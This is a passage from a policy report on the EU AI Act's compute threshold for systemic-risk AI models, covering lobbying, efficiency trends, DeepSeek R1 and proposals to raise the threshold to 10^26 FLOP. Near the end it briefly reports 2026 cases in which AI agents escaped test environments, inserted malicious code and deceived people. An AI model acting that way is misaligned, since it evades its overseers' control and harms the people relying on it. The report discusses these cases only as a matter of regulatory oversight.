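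Microsoft asked the AI Office to remove this rule. It argued that such small changes were unlikely to increase risk materially. It also argued that modifiers might have no way of knowing the base model's total, since the draft Code of Practice required developers to disclose it only to the authorities. Microsoft warned that companies might avoid minor safety improvements to stay below the threshold.

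The final guidelines do not contain the rule. The small company in the example has used far less than a third of the base model's compute, so it does not become a provider. But if the original developer did the same fine-tuning, the added compute would bring its total to 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP, and it would have to notify the Commission.

Microsoft's concern about safety improvements therefore still applies to original developers. Exempting safety training would remove the problem, but Erben and colleagues advised against it because safety and capability techniques are hard to tell apart and safety training can itself make a model more capable.

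The combined total can still matter for larger modifications. A company that used 4 × 10^24 FLOP to modify the same base model would pass the one-third mark and become a provider. Providers must count the compute behind any parameters they reuse, so its total would be 1.39 × 10^25 FLOP, and the ordinary presumption would seem to apply.

The one-third mark can also miss important changes. The law firm DLA Piper reports seeing institutions quickly and materially change open models' capabilities by fine-tuning them on fairly small datasets, with far less than a third of the original compute. The Commission can still act in such cases because the one-third figure in the guidelines is only indicative. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

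### Which requests the Commission met

| Issue | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines | Industry request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of estimates | Approximations that change the result by less than 5% presumed valid | Within 30%, in the provider's best judgement | Microsoft: flexibility. Frontier Model Forum: 5% |
| Synthetic data | Included, with reasonable estimates allowed | Included unless public | Microsoft: leave out |
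| Repeated calculations to save memory | Not mentioned | Left out | Frontier Model Forum: leave out |
| Limit for modifying a systemic-risk model | About 3 × 10^24 FLOP | A third of the original's compute | Microsoft: same limits for original developers and modifiers |
| Base model and modification together exceed 10^25 | Modifier becomes a systemic-risk provider | No separate rule | Microsoft: remove |
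| Estimate before the main training run | Pre-training compute only | All training compute | None in either paper |

Microsoft got most of what it wanted on estimation and small modifications, but little on synthetic data. The Commission said it allowed a wider margin because precise estimates are difficult, especially before training ends. It gave no reason in the guidelines for dropping the rule on combined totals. Microsoft was one of many participants in the consultation.

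The change in the last row of the table made the rules stricter. Under the draft, a developer planning 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and 2 × 10^24 of later training could have waited to notify until it knew the total would pass the threshold. Under the final guidelines, it has to include the later training in its first estimate.

Microsoft also did not get the equal treatment it wanted for original developers and modifiers. Under the draft guidelines, a developer that changed its own model enough would have created a new model. The final guidelines dropped that rule, so a company that keeps retraining one base model adds to a single running total of compute, while outside modifiers have the one-third allowance.

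The Commission has since kept to the one-third rule. In an FAQ that was online in April 2026, it wrote that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and that most fine-tuning will not give them provider duties. Under a separate AI Office FAQ from 2026, operational control over the resulting system is also a factor, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. This affects companies that fine-tune a closed model through its developer's online service without holding the parameters. The guidelines name control over the parameters as a possible factor in deciding who made a modification, so the Commission could attribute some of this fine-tuning to the original developer.

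## Whether training compute tracks capability and risk

Since Google's 2023 paper, companies' main objection to the 10^25 presumption has been that training compute does not measure risk. This objection combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that compute is a poor guide to a model's capabilities, and the second is that capabilities are a poor guide to the harm a model may cause. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from the language-model developer Cohere, makes this distinction and defends both claims. It draws on a longer essay, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), by Sara Hooker, who then headed Cohere's research lab. Hooker concluded that the thresholds governments had adopted were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

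### What compute predicts

The case for compute starts with scaling laws, which describe a regular relationship between the compute used in pre-training and how well a language model predicts the next piece of text. Researchers measure prediction error with a score called loss. Erben and colleagues reproduce a plot of 231 language models in which larger training runs clearly reach lower loss.

Their study was one of six from a pool of 15 outside experts that the Commission's Joint Research Centre ran from September 2024 to June 2025. They reviewed published research, worked through case studies and took compute figures from Epoch AI's database, but trained no models themselves. They also spoke informally with employees of AI companies because, apart from DeepSeek, the developers of reasoning models had disclosed little about their training.

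Low loss does not guarantee any particular skill. Erben and colleagues found that compute correlates only weakly with average performance across many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on a single task. This is a problem for regulators concerned about specific abilities, such as hacking. Hooker sees no scientific reason to set the threshold at 10^25 rather than a higher or lower number, because researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale.

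Erben and colleagues still consider compute the best proxy available before release. They would use it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, but they advise against using it to track a fixed level of ability over time. They recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year, with experts monitoring developments between reviews. They say their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

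The limited purpose of compute thresholds fits the Act, which defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. If every developer can reach the same capability with half the compute, the ranking of models by compute stays the same. The ranking becomes unreliable when some developers improve their efficiency much more than others.

### Algorithmic progress

Better model designs and training methods let developers reach a given ability with less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. No single benchmark works over many years, because early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100%. The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. They then related capability to compute:

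C = k × ln(F) + b

C is a model's capability score, F is its training compute, k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of the training method. The researchers estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation share algorithms and data and differ mainly in scale. Their average estimate was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take about 1.7 × 10^24 in a year and 2.8 × 10^23 in two.

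The estimate is very uncertain because it depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 models alone imply a fourfold annual saving and the Llama 3.1 models a twentyfold one. The full range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain AI, cites a similar range of estimates, from 3 to 60. At those rates, the equivalent of 10^25 FLOP after one year would be 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP at the low end and 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP at the high end. A regulator could not base a schedule of annual reductions on figures that far apart.

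Part of the disagreement may arise because efficiency gains depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its extrapolated gains between 2017 and 2023 to the move from an older network design to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes helped more at larger scales. A developer with little compute would then gain less than the average rate suggests, making it harder for a small training run to catch up with a large one. But efficiency could also improve faster near 10^25 FLOP than at smaller scales, which Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test.

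Erben and colleagues assumed that training compute, growing four- to fivefold a year, was still outpacing efficiency gains. The later central estimate, that efficiency improves sixfold a year, would mean the opposite. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, and better methods alone would have produced about 0.3. Growth in compute therefore explains a large share of progress, but probably less than half.

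### Better data

Data quality is one reason that compute explains only part of progress. Developers can remove duplicates and weak material from a training set, and Hooker cites research in which doing so made up for a smaller model or a shorter training run. She also cites a public leaderboard of open models, where the best models with 13 billion parameters or fewer improved from an average score of 38.59% to 77.15% in about two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed the older BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

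These comparisons are weaker evidence against a compute threshold than they first appear. They rank models by parameter count, which is only one factor in training compute. They also compare newer models with older ones, so part of the difference comes from the general progress described above. They show that a fixed threshold soon becomes outdated, but they don't show that compute fails to rank models from the same year.

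Gains that take little compute also tend to be narrow. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, developers once needed a model with about 34 billion parameters to score 80%. Erben and colleagues describe a 1.3-billion-parameter model that improved from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning on good synthetic data that used about 2% of its original training compute. Small models like this seem to lack larger models' ability to reason across subjects, so they are unlikely to match the most advanced general-purpose models, though they could be very good at one task.

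### Distillation and later training

Distillation can transfer much broader abilities to a smaller student model, whose compute total excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their calculation, so their sixfold saving does not include this effect.

In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) argue that a model below the threshold probably inherits risks if it is distilled from a model above it. Their paper, for the think tank CERRE, had support from Amazon and Microsoft, among others. As they read the Commission's guidelines, a distilled model counts as part of the original model's life cycle, and is therefore covered by the rule, if the original's provider distils it, but not if another company does.

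Training after pre-training also weakens the link between compute and capability. In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, Heim and Koessler (2024) reported that it could improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP could then perform like one trained with between 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25. They still advised counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total.

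Reinforcement learning soon made that advice outdated, as DeepSeek's reasoning models showed. Heim, who worked on both studies, later recommended, with Erben and colleagues, that developers count every training stage by default.

Even a complete count of training compute does not capture the gains from methods that use almost none. The Allen Institute's Tülu 405B, for example, had an extra training stage in which it learned from pairs of better and worse answers. This stage took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly an 80,000th of the original model's training compute, and raised the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. Erben and colleagues warn that such methods can improve particular abilities much more than the average, including some that matter for systemic risk.

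### Compute spent when the model is used

Users can also improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer, or by generating many attempts and choosing the best. The Act does not count this inference compute toward its threshold. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that inference compute could make a model below a training threshold as powerful as models above it. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in a single pass, but only 10^24 if it can sample repeatedly and reason at length.

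Extra inference compute can only partly substitute for training compute. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, a model of GPT-4's level might be unable to use most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference compute, but the article also shows a case in which results kept improving over a 10,000-fold increase. How much a weaker model gains depends on the task and the methods used with it.

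If inference compute counted toward the threshold, the same model could fall below it when answering a short question and above it when working on a hard problem for a day. Erben and colleagues leave inference out of the total because a model's users decide how much to spend on it. That is a sensible counting rule, but it does not make the total a better guide to capability. Developers know that customers will run their models for longer on hard tasks, and they can test the models under those conditions before release.

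### DeepSeek as a test case

DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 combined several of these methods. It took about 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, roughly 40% of the threshold. In spring 2025, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute", according to Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*. He also said that many models were probably already above the threshold, and that the Commission should adjust it over time and add benchmarks and other indicators. Out-Law pointed out that these two observations support opposite changes. A higher threshold would exclude some of the many models now above it, while a lower one would include models like DeepSeek's.

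By the Commission's own account, then, the presumption missed a frontier model, R1. Llama 3.1 405B, which Erben and colleagues call a recent frontier-level model, took about ten times as much compute to train. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, that tenfold saving equals about 15 months of ordinary progress, which makes the miss less dramatic.

R1's total may also leave out some of the compute behind it. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's model for training, according to a *Financial Times* report that Meyers and colleagues cite. If so, part of R1's ability came from compute that OpenAI had paid for.

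DeepSeek's example does not mean that frontier models will increasingly fall below 10^25 FLOP, because matching the leaders from below that line should get harder to do independently as long as the leaders keep scaling up and copy one another's methods. If the leaders train with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, a developer under the line has to be more than four times as efficient to match them. If they move to 4 × 10^26, it has to be more than 40 times as efficient. Distillation is the main exception, because the student benefits from the leader's own training. A higher threshold would be more likely to miss frontier models. A line at 10^26 would have been about 26 times R1's total compute.

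It was unclear what the Commission would do about R1. CSIS's *DeepSeek*, an analysis by a US think tank, expected one of the AI Office's first key decisions on interpreting the Act to be whether the systemic-risk duties applied to the model. MLex's *China's DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks* reported that an internal document showed the office was watching the company over government surveillance, military uses and misuse by malicious actors. These concerns do not depend on how much compute was used to train the model.

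### From capability to risk

Even a perfect measure of capability would leave much of a model's risk unexplained. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes capability as an imperfect proxy for risk, and training compute as an even less direct one.

One reason training compute may not track risk is that a compute threshold ignores whether a developer has trained its model to be safe. Hooker makes this point, as Google did in 2023.

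Risk also depends on how people can access a model, so two equally capable models can carry different risks. A company that offers its model only through an online service can monitor customers and block some uses, as Meyers and colleagues note. It loses most of that control once people can download the model.

Risk also depends on use. Cohere gives the example of a model that searches a historical archive, which can do less damage than a similar one that summarises hospital patients' notes. Developers can give a model search tools or connect it to other models, and Hooker warns that a chain of individually weak models can form a powerful system. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, finds a gap in the Act, which assigns systemic risk to models but may leave the systems through which people suffer harm without close oversight unless they fall into one of its predefined high-risk categories.

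Like Google's example, these arguments are stronger objections to using compute to measure risk than to using it to trigger testing. Most of them apply equally to a capability score. Capability does affect the stakes, as Heim and Koessler argue, because people use more capable models more widely and rely on them more. Hooker accepts that larger models tend to produce more toxic text and leak more of their training data, but points out that these problems appear far below 10^25 FLOP.

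Compute thresholds are harder to apply to specialist models. Some biology models learn from protein or DNA sequences instead of ordinary text, and they need much less compute than a leading chatbot. The 2023 US executive order therefore gave models trained mainly on biological sequences their own threshold of 10^23 operations. Hooker reports that a model called xTrimoPGLM used about six times that much, which is about 6% of the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. She saw no clear sign that the models above the US threshold were more dangerous than earlier ones, so they don't prove that models trained with little compute are harmful. They do show that one number cannot compare models from different fields, because a biology model could be the most capable of its kind and still use a small fraction of the EU threshold.

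Lowering the EU threshold might not help with a model that handles only protein sequences, because it may not count as general-purpose, just as the speech-transcription model in the Commission's guidelines does not. If so, the Commission could not designate it as a systemic-risk model either. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that some low-compute models could pose significant risks and expect other laws to address part of the problem.

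### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, who make the main defence of the threshold, accept much of this criticism. They call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They want regulators to use it only as an initial filter, to decide which models to examine further. They think tests and risk assessments should then determine what safeguards a model needs.

Compute suits that role because it is easy to calculate and, as the negotiators recognised, known before release. Outsiders such as cloud companies can help check the figure without seeing the model's design. Compute also tracks spending, so the threshold spares small developers the heaviest duties. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of $7 million for a 10^25 FLOP training run in 2024. They note that the price of compute falls by a factor of about 1.35 a year, so the same run would cost about $3.8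 million two years later. A fixed threshold therefore covers smaller companies over time.

Sources disagree on whether developers can get around the threshold. Heim and Koessler argue that a developer who cuts training compute will generally get a weaker model, and they regard efficiency gains as gradual progress rather than evasion. Cohere expects some developers to limit training compute and improve their models in other ways. Meyers and colleagues fear that companies and officials will focus on calculating or gaming the compute total instead of examining risks. A frontier model below the threshold escapes the presumption of systemic risk whether its developer wanted to avoid the rules or just to save money.

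Erben and colleagues suggest comparing a model's benchmark scores with its declared compute and investigating models that do unusually well for that compute. They propose this mainly to catch false reports, but it would also draw attention to an honestly reported, very efficient model such as R1.

The filter argument also depends on what happens to a model after the filter catches it. Notification and evaluation give the regulator information, but the Act also requires stronger cybersecurity and risk mitigation. Heim and Koessler accept such precautions at the compute threshold if regulators can lift any that prove unnecessary. The Act makes that difficult, since a provider's rebuttal is meant to succeed only "exceptionally". Meyers and colleagues infer that lawmakers worried more about missing risky models than about catching harmless ones. Carey criticises the classification as all-or-nothing.

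Meyers and colleagues, who criticize the compute threshold, suggest counting users instead, which they consider easier to measure and harder to game. Google objected in 2023 that nobody knows the number of users before release. Meyers and colleagues also expect the compute test to matter less as the AI Office gains experience and can apply the Act's fuller criteria. That view is compatible with using compute as a first filter now.

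Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a percentile of the models released each year, and would combine several measures into a risk index. Erben and colleagues similarly propose selecting the top 10 to 20 models. Both approaches would let the threshold change as the field advances, but they disagree about how much the selection should depend on compute.

### False positives and false negatives

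A compute threshold can produce false positives, which are models above the line that lack high-impact capabilities, and false negatives, which are models below it that have them. Companies often cite both as reasons to change the rule, but the two errors have different remedies.

| | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|
| Typical cause | The frontier moves on, or compute gets cheaper | Efficient training, distillation or heavy use of inference compute |
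| Example | An older model that newer ones have overtaken | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Main cost | Unneeded compliance work and AI Office staff time | A capable model avoids the duty to test for systemic risks |
| Possible remedy | Raise the threshold or exempt the model | Designate the model, add capability tests or lower the threshold |

False positives are likely to become more common. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. Few of these can match the most advanced models of that time, so most would be false positives under the Act's relative standard. Such forecasts are rough. Erben and colleagues' estimates of the number of models above 10^25 FLOP, made for three dates up to August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007.

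Some false positives would result from the type of model rather than its age. Each additional language takes up some of a model's capacity, so multilingual models tend to need more compute to perform as well in any one language. Hooker warns that a single threshold may penalise developers who try to serve many languages. This side effect would be awkward for the EU, which has 24 official languages.

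Raising the threshold removes false positives but misses more of the capable models, and lowering it does the reverse. Erben and colleagues would accept more misses, because the Commission can designate a capable model whatever its training compute. They regard a lower threshold as a last resort because it would cover many older models.

That division of labour makes sense only if the European Commission uses its power to designate models. The Commission says in a separate FAQ that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive, so officials can consider abilities that the compute total doesn't reflect. But the Commission or its scientific panel must first notice the model. DeepSeek was easy to notice because its app became famous within weeks. A distilled model that a company sells quietly to business customers could take much longer to find.

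## Proposals to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP

Raising the threshold is the simplest remedy for false positives. In June 2025, Microsoft's *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* recommended raising it to 10^26 FLOP "in the near term", ideally before the duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Microsoft argued that the 10^25 threshold was too blunt and covered "a broader range of less capable models than the regulation originally intended".

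Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the paper to the economy ministry in Berlin on 23 June, according to the German parliament's lobby register (*EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)*, 2025). The deadline was 40 days away, less time than the legal procedure for changing the threshold normally takes. The ministry cannot change the threshold itself, but it can press the Commission to do so.

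Microsoft did not explain why it chose 10^26 rather than a figure such as 5 × 10^25, or estimate how many fewer models the higher threshold would cover. It acknowledged that a compute test can overlook efficient models, and a higher threshold would miss more of them. To address this, Microsoft separately proposed capability tests. Erben and colleagues independently recommended 10^26 to the Commission.

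### Trade bodies and governments

German trade bodies wanted the threshold revised but did not propose a number. In *AI Act Simplification* (2025), also from June, Bitkom warned that any compute figure would soon be out of date and recommended reassessing the systemic-risk threshold every six months. Bitkom left out Microsoft's figure, although the drafting of their papers probably overlapped, since both contain two almost identical sentences on a grace period for the Code of Practice.

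In July, the Federation of German Industries (BDI, 2025) called the thresholds "arbitrary" and wanted more flexible ones based on actual risks that other laws do not address. It described the thresholds as depending on compute, user numbers or scale of deployment, although the presumption in Article 51(2) uses only compute. BDI was worried about companies that fine-tune other firms' models as well as those that build their own. A higher threshold would help some of the companies that fine-tune, because fewer of the models they adapt would carry systemic-risk duties that they could inherit.

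Not every trade body made the threshold a priority. CCIA Europe's *Position Paper on the European Commission's Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) made eight recommendations for amending the Act, and none concerned compute. This is only weak evidence that its members were content with 10^25, because CCIA wanted the amendments agreed quickly and the Commission can change the threshold without amending the Act.

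France asked for a revision five months before Microsoft did. In a document dated 20 January 2025, the French government urged the Commission to update the threshold and its accompanying criteria and indicators by 2 August (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). Bertuzzi and Comte mention no proposed figure. France also wanted a pause in new EU legislation, which is compatible with updating the threshold because the Commission can do so under the existing Act.

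By July, France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). Support for a change extended beyond people who wanted lighter regulation. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for his warnings about advanced AI, also supported revising the threshold, together with a mechanism for rebutting the presumption.

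Germany broadened its position that autumn. Its requests for the Digital Omnibus included new criteria that would look beyond computing power, according to heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*. The final amendments changed neither the criteria nor the threshold, and in April 2026 Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to an update.

### Which models and companies would leave

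Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models, the newest from mid-2025, that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It gives compute figures for 25 of them, and only two, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, are above 10^26. For the eight models without figures, Epoch AI judges only that they probably exceed 10^25.

The 33 models come from 12 developers. The table shows how a 10^26 FLOP threshold would affect them, with compute estimates in units of 10^25 FLOP.

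| Developer | Examples between 10^25 and 10^26 | Developer's position at 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok-2 (3.0) | Stays, because of Grok-3 (46) |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (3.6), Claude Sonnet 4 (5.0) | Stays if the estimate for Claude Opus 4 (15) is right |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (2.1), GPT-4o (3.8), GPT-4.5 (6.4) | Unclear: no figure for GPT-4.1 or o3 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra (5.0), Gemini 1.5 Pro (1.6) | Unclear: no figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
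| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B (3.8), Llama 4 Behemoth (5.2, unfinished) | Leaves |
| Mistral | Mistral Large (1.1), Mistral Large 2 (2.1) | Leaves |
| Nvidia | Nemotron-4 340B (1.8) | Leaves |
| ByteDance, Zhipu, Huawei | Doubao-pro (2.5), GLM-4-Plus (3.6), Pangu Ultra (1.1) | Leave |
| Aramco, Inflection | Metabrain (1.1), Inflection-2 (1.0) | Leave |

Eight of the 12 developers would have no listed model above the new threshold. Some of the eight may never have offered their listed models in the EU, so raising the threshold may release fewer than eight companies from duties. Newer models could also put some of them above the new threshold.

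Mistral is the only European company on the list. On these figures, the higher threshold, which France and Germany supported to help local firms, would mostly have benefited American and Chinese ones, though it could still help European companies that planned to cross 10^25 later. Epoch AI also reviewed Microsoft's releases exhaustively and listed none of its models, so the change Microsoft requested would at first have affected models made by other companies, including the OpenAI models that Microsoft sells through its cloud service.

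Many estimates of training compute are rough. Where developers disclose too little, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores, and in its own checks this method was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error of that size, GPT-4.5's true compute could be 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, above the proposed threshold. Epoch AI's range for Claude Opus 4 runs from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which includes the proposed threshold. Epoch AI also lists 22 models that probably used less than 10^25 FLOP but may have used more.

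A model that falls below a raised threshold would lose only the presumption that it has high-impact capabilities, and could still be placed in the stricter tier through the Act's other routes. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B no longer match the most advanced models, so their place in that tier depends on the presumption.

If the Commission raised the threshold before August 2027, when the grace period for older models ends, many of those models would leave the stricter tier before their providers had to meet its duties.

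### How long a higher threshold would last

Models above 10^26 FLOP are a recent development. In October 2024, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* recorded none, and the first in its data was Grok-3, released in February 2025. Forecasts made that spring show the number rising quickly:

| Source and date | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, count to mid-2025 | 33 | 2 |
| Epoch AI, forecast for the start of 2027 | Not given | About 30 (scenarios: 10 to 80) |
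| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast for the end of 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| Epoch AI, forecast for 2030 | Not given | 235 (scenarios: 61 to 528) |

The Epoch AI forecasts come from *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). They cover notable models and count several versions built on one training run as a single model. The low and high scenarios differ mainly in how much companies invest and how many of them train very large models.

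*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, uses a different method, which assumes that total AI compute grows about 4.1-fold a year and divides training compute among large and small models in the same pattern as in 2017 to 2023. The ranges in the table are the paper's 90% intervals. Kumar and Manning caution that the totals include models that may never reach the EU market and leave out companies that take on duties by modifying someone else's model.

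Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would cut the median projected count for the end of 2028 by about half. The reduction is much smaller than on the mid-2025 list because many more developers will have reached 10^26 FLOP by then.

Epoch AI's figures suggest that growth in training compute would offset a tenfold increase in the threshold in less than two years. It counted 33 models above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025 and expected about 30 above 10^26 at the start of 2027, some 18 months later. It also estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes about 17 months (log 10 ÷ log 5 = 1.43 years). If the Commission had adopted Microsoft's figure in August 2025, it would now face much the same argument about 10^26.

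### Why compute growth and efficiency pull in opposite directions

The case for a higher threshold rests on the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which is relative to the most advanced models. In late 2023, the largest model in Epoch AI's estimates was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold of 10^25 was a fifth of the largest training run. The largest known run is now xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Microsoft's figure of 10^26 would have restored the threshold to about a fifth of the largest run.

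A threshold of 10^26 FLOP may already be too low for that purpose. Grok 4 was released in July 2025, and if the largest runs have kept growing fivefold a year, the same ratio would now put the threshold near 10^27 FLOP. Developers disclose too little to confirm this.

Efficiency gains support a lower threshold if the aim is to cover every model capable of a given level of harm. At the sixfold annual improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated, training with 10^25 FLOP today achieves what would have taken about 2 × 10^27 three years ago. To keep covering the same capability, the threshold would have had to fall to about 5 × 10^22 FLOP over that period. That is below the 10^23 FLOP rule of thumb for classifying a model as general-purpose, so nearly every general-purpose model would be in the stricter tier.

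The two trends bear on different aims, so they do not simply cancel out. A threshold meant to identify the most capable models relative to others does not need to be lowered as long as all developers become more efficient together, but one meant to mark a fixed level of danger does, whatever the leading developers are doing. The Act contains elements of both, since its definition of systemic risk also refers to harm, and it does not specify whether better algorithms should raise or lower the threshold.

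The argument for raising the threshold is stronger under the relative standard, which is the one attached to the presumption. The argument's main weakness is that some developers use compute more efficiently than others, so a higher threshold gives developers like DeepSeek more room to match the leaders while staying below it.

### Supervision and the American thresholds

The AI Office also has more work when the threshold covers more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* warns that governments that underestimate the number of models may fail to build enough capacity to enforce their rules. Epoch AI similarly concludes that regulators with a compute threshold must either cope with many models or raise the threshold over time. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the Commission faced criticism in October 2026 over the pace and resourcing of AI Act enforcement.

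The number of models somewhat overstates the burden. The 33 models came from 12 developers, and a company with eight models can use one risk management framework for all of them, although it still has to report on each. The AI Office can also focus on the most capable models without changing the law, but that helps the regulator more than the companies, which still have to meet their duties for every model.

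Consistency with American law is another reason for choosing 10^26. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The law's heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also uses 10^26. Microsoft did not make this argument in its paper, which it sent before either bill was signed, but the figure was already familiar from President Biden's 2023 executive order.

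A shared threshold would let a company treat the same models as frontier models in California and the EU, but the company would still need two compute calculations. California counts the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, while the Commission's guidelines also include the compute used to generate private synthetic data. A model just below 10^26 FLOP under California's rules could therefore exceed that threshold under the EU's.

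The American threshold was also originally meant for future models, whereas the EU's covered existing ones. No known model had reached 10^26 FLOP when Biden signed his executive order. The American laws show that a threshold of 10^26 is workable, but they are poor evidence that models below it are safe.

### Reasons to keep 10^25

The security incidents of 2026 make it harder to argue for lighter duties. Uuk reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, cited cases that summer in which AI agents escaped their test environments, inserted malicious code and deceived people. She used them to argue for international safety rules and continued enforcement of the Act, but did not link them to the compute threshold.

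That link depends on how much compute went into training the models involved. If they were the leading companies' newest models, they were probably well above 10^26 FLOP, and raising the threshold to that level would not have removed their developers' duties. The incidents are a reason to supervise the most advanced models closely, and a regulator might do that better with fewer models to watch.

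Models that trail the frontier are a greater concern. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were only six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities. The best of them was GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, formerly Zhipu. If an efficient developer can build such a model with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, a higher threshold would remove the developer's automatic duty to test it for systemic risks before release. This testing matters more for open-weight models because developers cannot recall downloaded copies.

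There is little sign so far of a general rise in harm. Epoch AI polled US adults in June and September 2026 and found no detectable increase in the share experiencing cyber incidents. But polls of individuals would miss many attacks on companies and public bodies, and three months is a short time to look for a trend.

Supporters of the current threshold can also point out that the Act already allows a provider to rebut the presumption for a weak model, so a few false positives do less harm than their number suggests. But rebuttal works better for one unusual model than for a hundred ordinary ones, because each provider has to make its own case and exemptions are meant to be exceptional. If most models above the threshold are no longer advanced, changing the threshold is more efficient than exempting them individually.

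### Thresholds that move with the frontier

Kumar and Manning also studied frontier-connected thresholds, which are set relative to the largest training run to date. In their median forecast, a threshold at a tenth of that run's compute would capture 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. That is close to the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues wanted the rule to identify. The number captured each year stays roughly stable, while the count above any fixed threshold keeps growing.

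With Grok 4 as the largest training run, the threshold would be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. By Epoch AI's estimates, Grok-3, Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.5 and the unfinished Llama 4 Behemoth would be above it, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra would be almost exactly on it. That threshold is half of Microsoft's figure, so a moving threshold would not necessarily have been more generous to companies in 2025.

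One very large run could move such a threshold abruptly. Before Grok-3, the largest run for which Epoch AI gives a figure was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which would have set the threshold at 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Grok-3 would have raised it to 4.6 × 10^25. GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B would then no longer have been covered, although the models themselves had not changed. Their providers might welcome that, but a company planning a new model would not know which duties to expect, because these would depend on a competitor's training run.

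Regular reviews would avoid sudden jumps in the threshold. Bitkom's six-month interval would have let the Commission respond to Grok-3 within half a year while keeping a published number that companies could plan around. A fixed schedule of increases is also possible because Epoch AI's estimate of compute growth is fairly precise, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold a year.

Reviews and a moving threshold would both require reliable compute figures for the largest training runs, which companies rarely publish. The AI Office has better data than outside researchers because providers must send it their compute estimates for every model above 10^25 FLOP. It could use those notifications to calculate a new threshold each year and publish the result without revealing any company's total. If it raised the threshold, it would stop receiving automatic notifications for models between the old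 and new thresholds, and would have less information on how capable such models were becoming.

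## Proposals to classify models by tested capability

In 2023, Google proposed testing what trained models can do and classifying them by the results, an approach it compared to crash tests. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would instead keep compute as a proxy for capability.

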